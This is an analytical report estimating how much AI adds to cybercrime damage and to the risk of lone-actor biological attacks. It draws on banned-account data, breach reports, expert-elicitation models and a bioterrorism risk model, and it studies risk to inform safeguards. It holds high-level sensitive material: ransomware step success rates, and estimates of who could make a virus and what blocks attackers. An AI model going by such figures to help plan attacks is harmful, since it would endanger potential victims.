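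*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis, describes 832 banned accounts. It doesn't independently confirm the Verizon findings, because Anthropic had given Verizon 11 of the 12 months of data it uses. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network they had already entered. Most of the help came during preparation, where victims couldn't see it. If that is typical of attackers in general, victims miss a good deal of AI use.

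The most quoted result is that the share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. An actor who builds working malware but never deploys it can still score well above zero. Guru and colleagues designed the score this way so that their detection systems would catch such actors early. They note that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise in the score does not by itself show that harm rose.

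The increase may also be partly due to better detection, as Guru and colleagues grant. If a third of all malicious users were at medium risk or higher throughout the year, and Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at catching them but no better at catching the rest, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in who was using Claude. That would be a big improvement for six months, so better detection probably isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic also saw 8.9% more requests to discover accounts inside a network and 8.6% fewer for phishing, but those figures come from the same banned accounts and could reflect the same change in detection.

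Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from those it had banned because it had enough detail to map what they did. Four fifths of the actors used Claude Code, a tool in which the model does programming tasks largely on its own. That share may reflect how attackers now work, or the selection may have inflated it, because a long coding session gives investigators far more to map than three questions in a chat window.

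We can't calculate the share of cyberattacks that involve AI from these figures, because Anthropic's data provide a numerator but no denominator. Dividing its 832 accounts by Verizon's 22,000 breaches would give 3.8%, but that percentage would be meaningless because an account is not an attack. Some of the banned users may never have attacked anyone, while the espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The 832 also leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, everyone who used another company's model and everyone who ran an open-weight model on their own hardware. The 22,000 leave out breaches that nobody discovered or reported to Verizon, and there is no reason to expect these gaps to cancel out.

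### How 31% became an AI statistic

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) also reports that attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, counting only those with a known way in and excluding employees' errors and misuse. It doesn't attribute any part of the 31% to AI, although other people writing about the figure have linked it to AI.

The confusion started with Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which said that nearly a third of all breaches "start with vulnerability exploitation in an AI world." The same day, Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) opened by reporting that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) was headlined "AI Helped Hackers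 Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches." Three days after the press release, an official notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), repeated the claim at the top and cited Hackread as its source. The text below the notice's headline correctly stated that 31% of breaches involved software vulnerabilities.

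AI may well have helped with some of those break-ins. Verizon reports that attackers use it to cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. But Verizon also attributes the rise to organizations falling behind on repairs. They fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the typical organization had 50% more of them to fix. AI's involvement could also exceed 31%, because attackers can use AI to write phishing messages or to work on a network they entered with a stolen password.

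Other data show a different trend in exploited vulnerabilities. Sophos (2026), a security company, commissioned a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers at organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Exploited vulnerabilities fell by 14 percentage points to 18% of root causes, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), while malicious email and phishing together reached half. The survey covers only ransomware, and only organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees, which may explain part of the difference. Still, break-ins through software flaws often leave traces in victims' logs, whereas a chatbot's help is harder to see. If two large datasets show different trends for these break-ins, figures on chatbots' help deserve much less trust.

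### Investigations and the newest models

Professional investigators are better placed than victims to reconstruct an attack. The consultancy S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025 and identified 67 separate ransomware groups behind them, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). DLA Piper adds that AI adoption by both attackers and defenders is putting new pressure on organizations. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that most successful intrusions still start from known, preventable conditions, such as exposed services and weak identity controls, and that AI mainly shortens the time before attackers exploit them. These findings fit Beaumont's account of how intruders get in, but they would also fit if most of those intruders had used a chatbot while they worked.

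Nearly all of this evidence predates the strongest hacking models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave selected organizations access for defensive work because the model can find and exploit software flaws. Verizon's breach data ends in November 2025, IBM's in February 2026, and Anthropic's data on banned accounts in March 2026. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) suggests that later editions of Verizon's report could show even more exploitation of vulnerabilities, and Verizon's analysts warned that their assessment might be obsolete by publication.

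THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) rounds up findings released around the Black Hat security conference in August. Attackers were using familiar methods but moving fast. Identity or privilege problems featured in 75% of completed investigations, and attackers were spreading through networks in under 30 minutes. The round-up also includes a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks that its autonomous research system had examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, 99.4% of them previously unreported. Attackers with a comparable system could find such flaws too. An investigator would see that the intruder had exploited an unknown flaw, but not that an AI had found it.

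### What range the evidence supports

The table leaves out the withdrawn MIT figure, which doesn't measure involvement at all.

| Source | Figure | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2.2% | Internet crime complaints that mention AI | 2025 |
| IBM, via Security Management | 25% | Data breaches at 602 organizations | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Proofpoint | 65% | Ransomware victims who say AI made the attack more effective | Published July 2026 |
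| Semperis | 84% | Ransomware victims, or attacks, with AI use "in some way" | Published October 2026 |

No single range holds for all cyberattacks, because the answer depends on what counts as involvement. If it means that the attacker used AI for anything, IBM's figure of a quarter is the most usable starting point for breaches at companies up to early 2026, because it is a share of breaches in a stated period. The true figure is probably higher, given how much AI use happens during preparation, and it could be most attacks. Verizon found that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and criminals have little reason to adopt it more slowly. Nothing published so far justifies a range narrower than a quarter to nearly all.

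If involvement means AI itself carried out part of the break-in, the share of attacks involving AI was probably small until March 2026. Only 6.5% of the actors in Anthropic's data, all of whom were already using AI, used Claude to move through a victim's network. There is no good figure under either definition for the period since Mythos Preview.

This uncertainty makes the attributable share uncertain too. With the multiplier of 1.5 from the earlier example, the attributable share is about 8% if AI is involved in 25% of attacks and 28% if it is involved in 84%, though the average multiplier would probably be lower for a count broad enough to reach 84%.

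## How much cybercrime damage does AI add?

Estimating how many dollars of cybercrime damage AI adds requires an estimate of the total damage. Published estimates of that total range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) reports a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the nonprofit research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), estimates about $500 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of that prediction. Its purpose is to give AI companies and governments a baseline for judging how much harm a given percentage increase would mean.

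### Where the $500 billion comes from

Lukosiute and colleagues started by collecting 27 estimates. They took seven directly from their sources and calculated the other 20 from data such as victim surveys, complaint records, payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets and reports of what scammers earn. The damage from each type of crime is the number of potential victims multiplied by the fraction who become victims and by the average loss, and the total is the sum across types. Each kind of data introduces a different error into this calculation. Databases of publicized breaches overstate the average loss because small incidents rarely make the news. Complaint records understate the number of victims, and cryptocurrency tracing misses everyone who paid by bank transfer.

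Their own estimate has three parts. An academic survey of Americans, scaled up to the world, gives about $200 billion a year in money taken from individuals. A UK government survey of businesses, also scaled up, gives another $200 billion in stolen money and response costs. Spending on security adds about $100 billion. The 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Surveys of random samples don't depend on victims filing a report, but scaling from two rich countries to the whole world is a large extrapolation.

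The total includes ordinary online fraud as well as hacking, but leaves out lost business, damaged reputations and stolen intellectual property. It also includes security spending, which makes the share of damage attributable to AI harder to interpret. If companies spent 20% more on security because of news about AI hackers, the total would rise by $20 billion even if no additional attacks succeeded.

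Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues show how two adjustments can close the gap. If victims report only a tenth of losses, the US figure becomes $166 billion, and scaling it up to the world economy, which is 3.8 times the size of the American one, gives $631 billion. The factor of ten rests on a remark by the head of the FBI's complaint center that complaints represented 10–12% of US victims in 2016. But people who lose a lot of money are probably more likely to report it, so the share of losses reported may be higher than the share of victims who report. If 90% of losses were reported, the same calculation would give $70 billion.

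The survey-based estimate puts the world's direct losses between $200 billion and $400 billion, depending on how much of the business figure is response costs. If the scaling by economic output is right, this implies that victims report between 16% and 32% of the dollars they lose, which is between the other estimates.

None of these totals is precise enough to show AI's effect. A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, which is too small to detect when the confidence interval spans a factor of ten. Reported losses are more precise, but they don't isolate AI's effect either. They rose by $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in 2025, so even if all of that was new, it would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The rest could come from AI use that victims didn't notice, better reporting, or growth unrelated to AI. Cybercrime has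 grown for other reasons before. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how criminals who sell ready-made attack services brought in people with little technical skill and raised the volume of attacks.

Experts sometimes count all the damage from attacks that involve AI instead of estimating how much AI adds. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, wrote that attacks that "include AI" already cost far more than $20 billion a year. That may well be right, since $20 billion is only 4% of GovAI's baseline, but most of those attacks might have happened without AI.

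### From benchmark scores to dollars

If AI's contribution doesn't show up in the totals, the alternative is to build it up from individual attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this. They object that AI developers usually test what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes some threshold, without ever estimating the harm. Their method has six steps:

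1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help.
4. Pick a measurable indicator of AI ability, such as the score on a hacking benchmark.
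5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times, which produces a range for the yearly damage.

The fifth step is the weakest because no data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's success rate. Murray and colleagues accept that there is too little data on AI-caused harm to validate such models. They point out that a predicted tenfold increase in damage would be easy to check against yearly totals. However, a predicted increase of 20% would not be easy to check this way.

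*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from largely the same group at the risk-management organization SaferAI, applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails to elite state hackers stealing secrets, and include data theft with purchased passwords, brokers who sell access to networks, attacks that knock websites offline, ransomware, and sabotage of infrastructure. Each scenario compares a baseline with negligible use of AI to a case where every attacker has unrestricted access to it. The second case corresponds to an involvement share of 100% with no working safeguards, so if AI multiplies the damage in a scenario by M, the attributable share is 1 − 1/M.

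### One scenario, step by step

The most detailed scenario is ransomware against small firms, those with 75 to 250 employees. Gangs of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal operation. They break in through unpatched software, steal the data, lock the files and demand payment for both.

There is no register of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimate their number, starting from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. About 40% of the gangs target firms of this size, about 40% of those both steal and lock data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves roughly ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

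They estimate that a gang attempts 200 attacks a year, with a range of 75 to 500, based on three rough calculations. Staff time would allow about 150. Dividing known successes per criminal by the chance of success suggests 350. A gang that needs one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated would have to make 400 attempts.

An attempt succeeds only if every step does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reuse the baseline probabilities from this scenario:

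| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Lock the files | 80% |

Multiplying these gives 8.4%, so ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 170 times. Around 30% of victims pay, and the scenario assumes an average ransom of about $100,000, so the gangs would collect about $5 million a year. Victims would also have to pay for recovery. The total is a tiny part of $500 billion because the scenario is so narrow.

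If AI made each of the seven steps 10% more likely to succeed (60% becoming 66%, for example), the improvements would compound and nearly double the chance of the whole attack succeeding. Even if every step became certain, the success rate could rise only twelvefold, whereas the model sets no limit on the number of gangs or attempts.

Murray and colleagues estimated that AI increased both the number of gangs attacking small firms and the number of successful attacks. For large companies, they estimated little change in the number of attackers and only a modest rise in successful attacks. The small-firm estimates reflect two limits on AI's effect. AI can't do much to help an intruder spread through a network whose parts are isolated from each other. And whether a victim pays depends mostly on its finances, backups and insurance, which a better-written ransom note doesn't change.

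### Human experts and simulated ones

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI in this scenario. Each had to give 50 estimates, for ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, with ranges and reasons. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the others Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

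The team compared the humans' estimates with the simulated experts' on the small-firm scenario. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by up to 70%, for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage per attack. These quantities are multiplied together, so if all three are 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about total damage, and in places the humans' estimate of the increase was more than ten times the simulated one.

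The human estimates aren't a reliable benchmark either. One person gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. They also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities.

With the best models of October 2025, the estimates rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. They fell for elite espionage and for ransomware against large companies, which would make AI's attributable share negative. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but part of the fall is an artifact. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.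 The nine scenarios can't be added up to a global total, since each covers only a narrow type of attack.

### A total for all cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues attempt a global total. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, grouped into five tiers of attacker, and for each kind they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They chose the inputs so that the ten results add up to GovAI's $500 billion. Then they estimate what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface. This is hypothetical, because Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to that model. (The paper also has multipliers for other ways of releasing it, which belong with the question of what safeguards prevent.)

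For phishing that steals passwords, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed. That adds $19.2 billion. The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion:

| Tier | Kinds of attack | Baseline | Added by AI | AI's share of the new total |
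|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 18% |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 14% |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 11% |
| 4 | Unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.4% |
| 5 | Critical infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | Under 0.1% |
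| All | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 12% |

The attributable share is 67.9 / 567.9, or 12%. The inputs are guesses by Anterola and colleagues, who call them "author-calibrated priors" and say that nobody should use them for release decisions without independent validation.

The most important guess is the number of extra attempts. Even if the extra attempts in the first three tiers succeeded no more often than existing ones, AI would still add about $55 billion, or 10% of the total. So the 12% comes mostly from the assumption that AI adds 10–20% more attempts in these tiers, which no measurement supports.

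Some of the baseline inputs look doubtful too. For ransomware against small firms, the paper uses 500,000 attempts a year with a 20% success rate, or 100,000 successful attacks. Murray and colleagues cite a count of about 2,500 ransomware attacks on companies of all sizes in the first quarter of 2025, a rate of about 10,000 a year. Many victims never appear in such counts, but nine out of ten would have to be missing for both figures to be right.

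The table below shows the results at the two ends of GovAI's confidence interval. Anterola and colleagues scale the added harm in proportion to the baseline, so their share stays at 12% for any baseline. This makes the share look more certain than it is. If the added harm were estimated from separate evidence and stayed at $67.9 billion, the share would depend heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Added harm, if it scales | Share | Share if added harm stays at $67.9 billion |
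|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 12% | 40% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 12% | 12% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 12% | 6% |

The involvement figures for ransomware and data breaches offer one way to test the 12%. If attacks that use AI cause a quarter of all harm, AI would have to multiply the damage from those attacks by 1.9 to account for 12% of the total. If they cause 84%, a multiplier of 1.17 would be enough. Both multipliers seem possible.

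Most of the $67.9 billion doesn't depend on Mythos Preview. The total is still $49.9 billion, or 9%, for models that never complete the 32-step simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use as their main measure of ability. Those were the models that criminals could use in 2025, so the FBI's data for that year offer another test of the estimate. Complaints mentioning AI made up 4.3% of reported losses. For the 9% to be right, victims must have failed to notice AI in at least half of the losses that involved it, which is quite plausible given how little of an attack they see.

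### Worms and other rare disasters

Another assumption is that the top two tiers contribute almost nothing to the $67.9 billion. This matters most for computer worms, which spread from machine to machine on their own. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both struck in 2017, after someone leaked hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Their combined cost averages $1.2 billion a year over 2017 to 2025, but all of the damage came in one year. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code contained an accidental kill switch, and Halstead and Righetti think that a worst-case version of either worm could have cost around $100 billion.

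They argue that the main obstacle to another such worm is obtaining an "elite exploit," a way to take control of widely used software remotely, with high privileges and without the user clicking on anything. In a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit alone in three months. By default, the AI was an open-weight model without safeguards.

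Under that assumption, the median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year, so AI would account for 50–80% of it. A separate calculation, which covers only the first major worm, gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they had read a draft of the report first, so their broad agreement with it on the size of the risk only weakly confirms its estimate. They disagreed a lot about whether states would be willing to release a worm and about how capable mid-level attackers already are. Most thought that safeguards on a closed model would reduce the risk compared with open release, as would giving defenders a four-month head start, but they disagreed about how much. When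 the survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview, the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

Adding $10 billion a year for worms would raise the 12% only to 13.5%. But an annual average hides how rare and severe these losses can be. A 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion worm adds $2 billion to expected annual damage, yet the incident data would show no such worm in 49 years out of 50. Still larger events have no record to estimate from. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would need to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack so far.

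Asking experts for averages is a poor way to account for such events. Murray and colleagues suspect that their experts did not fully consider extreme damage, and suggest modeling it separately.

### What could move the 12%

Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attempts that AI brings, so they leave out the added harm from gangs that would have attacked anyway but now succeed more often because of AI. If all existing attempts in the first three tiers also had the higher success rates, the added harm would be $164 billion, and the attributable share would be 25%. If only some existing criminals use AI, the share would fall between their 12% and this 25%.

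The success rates are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use 60% for attacks on large companies, because Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten tries. Multiplying the step probabilities from the ransomware scenario gives 8.4% for the same rate. They describe this sevenfold gap as an open question. With the lower figure, the total added harm would be about $52 billion, or 9.5%.

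Multiplying step probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability applies to the attackers who got through the earlier steps, who tend to be more skilled and to have weaker victims. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 30% of the time. The average is 60% per step, and multiplying the two averages suggests that 36% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 45%, because the skilled gangs complete both steps 81% of the time and the others 9%. Murray and colleagues ask experts for probabilities that take the previous step into account, but it is hard to know whether people manage to do this in their heads.

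The limit on attack volume could matter more than either of these. Anterola and colleagues treat extra attempts as a fraction of existing ones, which makes sense while people run the attacks. An AI that ran whole attacks itself could launch as many as its owner could pay for. If it doubled the number of ransomware attacks on large companies, instead of adding 10%, AI's share of all cybercrime damage would rise from 12% to 26%. There are tens of millions of small firms, so a shortage of victims wouldn't stop gangs from expanding. The simulated experts in the nine scenarios expected other limits, such as a lack of infrastructure and a greater risk of attracting the police. They never rated the number of attempts per attacker as the main source of change, but they were judging models that could do much less on their own.

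The baseline also already includes some harm from AI. Anterola and colleagues label the $500 billion a "no-AI" figure, but the UK survey behind part of it dates from 2025, when criminals were using chatbots. If the baseline already includes the $49.9 billion that the paper attributes to earlier models, then the harm without AI is about $450 billion, the total with Mythos Preview is $518 billion, and AI's share is 13%. The share barely changes, but the observable increase after the release is $18 billion instead of $67.9 billion. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by relying mostly on figures from before criminals widely adopted AI, but their data is older as a result. Double counting between types of crime may also inflate the total, because a stolen password can lead to a ransomware attack, and the harm may then appear under both phishing and ransomware.

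Finally, the $67.9 billion leaves out defenders' use of AI. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the first two tiers, where email providers and security companies can use AI to filter attacks on a huge scale. If filtering stopped half the harm that AI adds in those tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, or 8%. Defenders' AI would also stop ordinary attacks, and preventing 26% of the baseline harm in the first two tiers would cancel out the entire $67.9 billion.

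Even if AI reduces cybercrime overall, a safeguard could still be worth having, because AI misuse could account for a tenth of the cybercrime that remains. A filter that blocks criminals leaves defenders' AI in place, so the right comparison is with a world in which only attackers have lost AI. A filter that also refused defenders' requests would give up some of the protection AI provides.

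## What can past biological attacks tell us about AI's share of the risk?

Cybercrime does damage every day, so estimates of AI's share can start from a yearly total, but hardly any such total exists for biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. None of those attacks started an epidemic, and all happened before ChatGPT existed, so AI's share of the harm was zero. Yet the study's model of future attacks implies that AI could account for about 85% of the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic.

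### What counts as a biological attack

Counts of past attacks differ severalfold because they include different things. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or one every 18 months. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists 123 events between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year. That count covers all violent groups and individuals outside governments, and its most common agent is ricin, a plant poison that can't spread between people. Righetti uses a narrower count, which includes only individuals who tried to obtain a biological agent other than a toxin. It has 13 from 1993 to 2024, or about two every five years.

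Many recorded biological incidents hurt nobody. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 review of 42 bioterrorism incidents since 1972 and 24 biocrimes (poisonings and other attacks without a political motive) since 1990, including hoaxes and threats. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents killed anyone: the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the US. The 24 biocrimes caused one death. An analyst who counts incidents will therefore see a steady risk of about two a year, even though almost all the deaths happened in 2001.

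All of these counts exclude attacks by governments. Righetti notes that Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons program killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. Including it would increase the deaths since 1970 at least tenfold, although not all of its weapons were biological.

Failed attempts are even harder to count, because the police may never publicize a plot that they stop or that someone abandons. The US has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought more than ten people a year intend such an attack, over 30 times the rate of publicly known incidents.

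### What zero events can rule out

For epidemics, every count gives the same number, zero. That still puts an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the chance of an epidemic attack is p in every year, whatever happened in other years. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so high that n quiet years had less than a 5% chance of happening, we could reasonably reject it. The highest value that survives is:

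p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The limit for the 50 years from 1970 to 2019 is 5.8% a year, so the record is compatible with an annual probability of 5% or 0.0001%.

Perhaps not all 50 years should count. Synthetic biology has existed as a field for only about 20 years, and before that a lone attacker had far fewer ways to build a virus. Twenty years without an epidemic attack give a limit of 14%. The four years since ChatGPT's release give a limit of 53%, so the lack of an attack in that time is almost no evidence about AI.

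The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but terrorism tends to come in waves, so a quiet period may only mean that the next wave hasn't started. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

The range is even wider for deaths. Using Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic attack on average, the 5.8% limit would allow 145,000 expected deaths a year, whereas the nine recorded deaths average one every five or six years.

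Anterola and colleagues estimate AI's contribution to cybercrime in dollars but decline to do the same for biology. They can use data on real breaches to correct a bad guess in their cyber model, but nobody has observed how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often those attempts succeed or how much harm they do. More careful expert interviews can refine the estimates, but there are no outcomes to test them against.

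### A model built from six estimates

The risk as a whole has no precedent, so Righetti splits it into parts that have some. The model covers only epidemics caused by lone actors. A lone actor here means up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organization, and an epidemic means a contagious outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six quantities.

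One is the number of people with the education and money to try. Righetti started from US degree statistics, scaled them up to the world and removed people who couldn't afford a laboratory. This left about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

Righetti next estimates the chance that such a person could make a known virus in a good laboratory with nobody trying to stop them. Some of the experts interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought that most novices could manage. Righetti settles on 20% for biology PhDs, 1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These figures allow for people giving up. Of those who would put in a month of work, perhaps a third would last three months and 8% a year. Righetti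 bases these dropout estimates on past terrorist plots and checks them against how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

An attacker also has to get past practical obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police. Of 48 individuals who sought biological agents, ten got one. Righetti compares this with presidential assassination plots, which should be harder (two of 32 injured their target), and with major heists, which should be easier (18 of 23 succeeded). People skilled enough to make a virus are probably also better than average at avoiding arrest, so their chance of success should be higher. In the text, Righetti raises it to 50% for people without a biology PhD, but the calculation uses 26% for them and 65% for biology PhDs. The summary tables appear to mislabel these figures as the chance of being caught or stopped, since the model uses them as the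 chance of success.

Intent is the hardest quantity to estimate. Righetti needs the fraction of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to start an epidemic, and compares it with more common kinds of violence. About one in 3 million airline pilots commits murder-suicide each year, and the US has about one mass shooting a year for every 12 million adults. Wanting to start an epidemic is surely rarer than either, probably by a factor of ten or more, so these rates give an upper limit. For a lower limit, Righetti estimates how many people hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity, and multiplies that by the fraction of extremists in other movements who turn violent. The rate based on known cases of individuals who sought biological agents is between these limits, at about one per 100 million STEM graduates a year.

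The model uses a rate of one in 33 million for STEM graduates. It uses ten times that rate for biology PhDs, who know more about the option and are more likely to succeed, and a third of the STEM rate for everyone else.

A release may also fail to cause an epidemic. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it spreads despite countermeasures. This gives 16%, though the model uses 20%. The death toll, based on data from natural epidemics, averages 2.5 million and ranges from 100,000 to 10 million.

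The table works through the central values.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 5.85 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

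The three groups add up to 7.67 attacks per 1,000 years. If one in five starts an epidemic, that makes 1.5 epidemics per 1,000 years, or an annual probability of 0.15%. Righetti gets the same result from 100,000 simulations that draw each quantity at random from its range. The middle 90% of the simulated annual probabilities run from 0.02% to 1.4%.

### Adding AI to the model

Righetti then imagines an AI that meets two conditions. In a randomized trial, it enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Only laboratory trials can show whether a real model meets the first condition. The scenario leaves out safeguards so that it can show what they would be worth.

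An AI that can do this for STEM graduates would probably help other people too, so Righetti raises the technical ability of all three groups. Righetti also doubles the likelihood that people in the two less expert groups will try, assuming that more people will attempt something if they expect to succeed.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make a virus | 40% | 11% | 1% |
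| Would try in a given year | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 |

The total is now 56.4 attacks per 1,000 years, which gives an annual probability of 1.1%. Righetti's simulations give 1.05%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000). At the US government's value of about $8.75 million per death, the extra 12,000 deaths are worth about $100 billion a year. That is more than the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to AI in their hypothetical cybercrime case.

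The death figures are lower than simple multiplication would suggest. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000. Righetti reports the middle of the simulated results, while 2.5 million is an average raised by a few enormous epidemics. Comparing the 2,000 or the 14,000 with an average, such as yearly road deaths, would therefore understate the biological risk.

### Where the 85% comes from

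AI's attributable share of the risk in this scenario is (1.05 − 0.15) / 1.05, or 86%. With the rounded figure of 1.0% that Righetti uses in the summary, it is 85%. The same formula applied to past epidemic attacks gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, because there have been no such attacks, with or without AI.

Waiting for more data won't soon show whether the risk of an epidemic attack is closer to 1.05% or 0.15% a year. The chance of a decade without one would be 90% at the higher risk and 98.5% at the lower.

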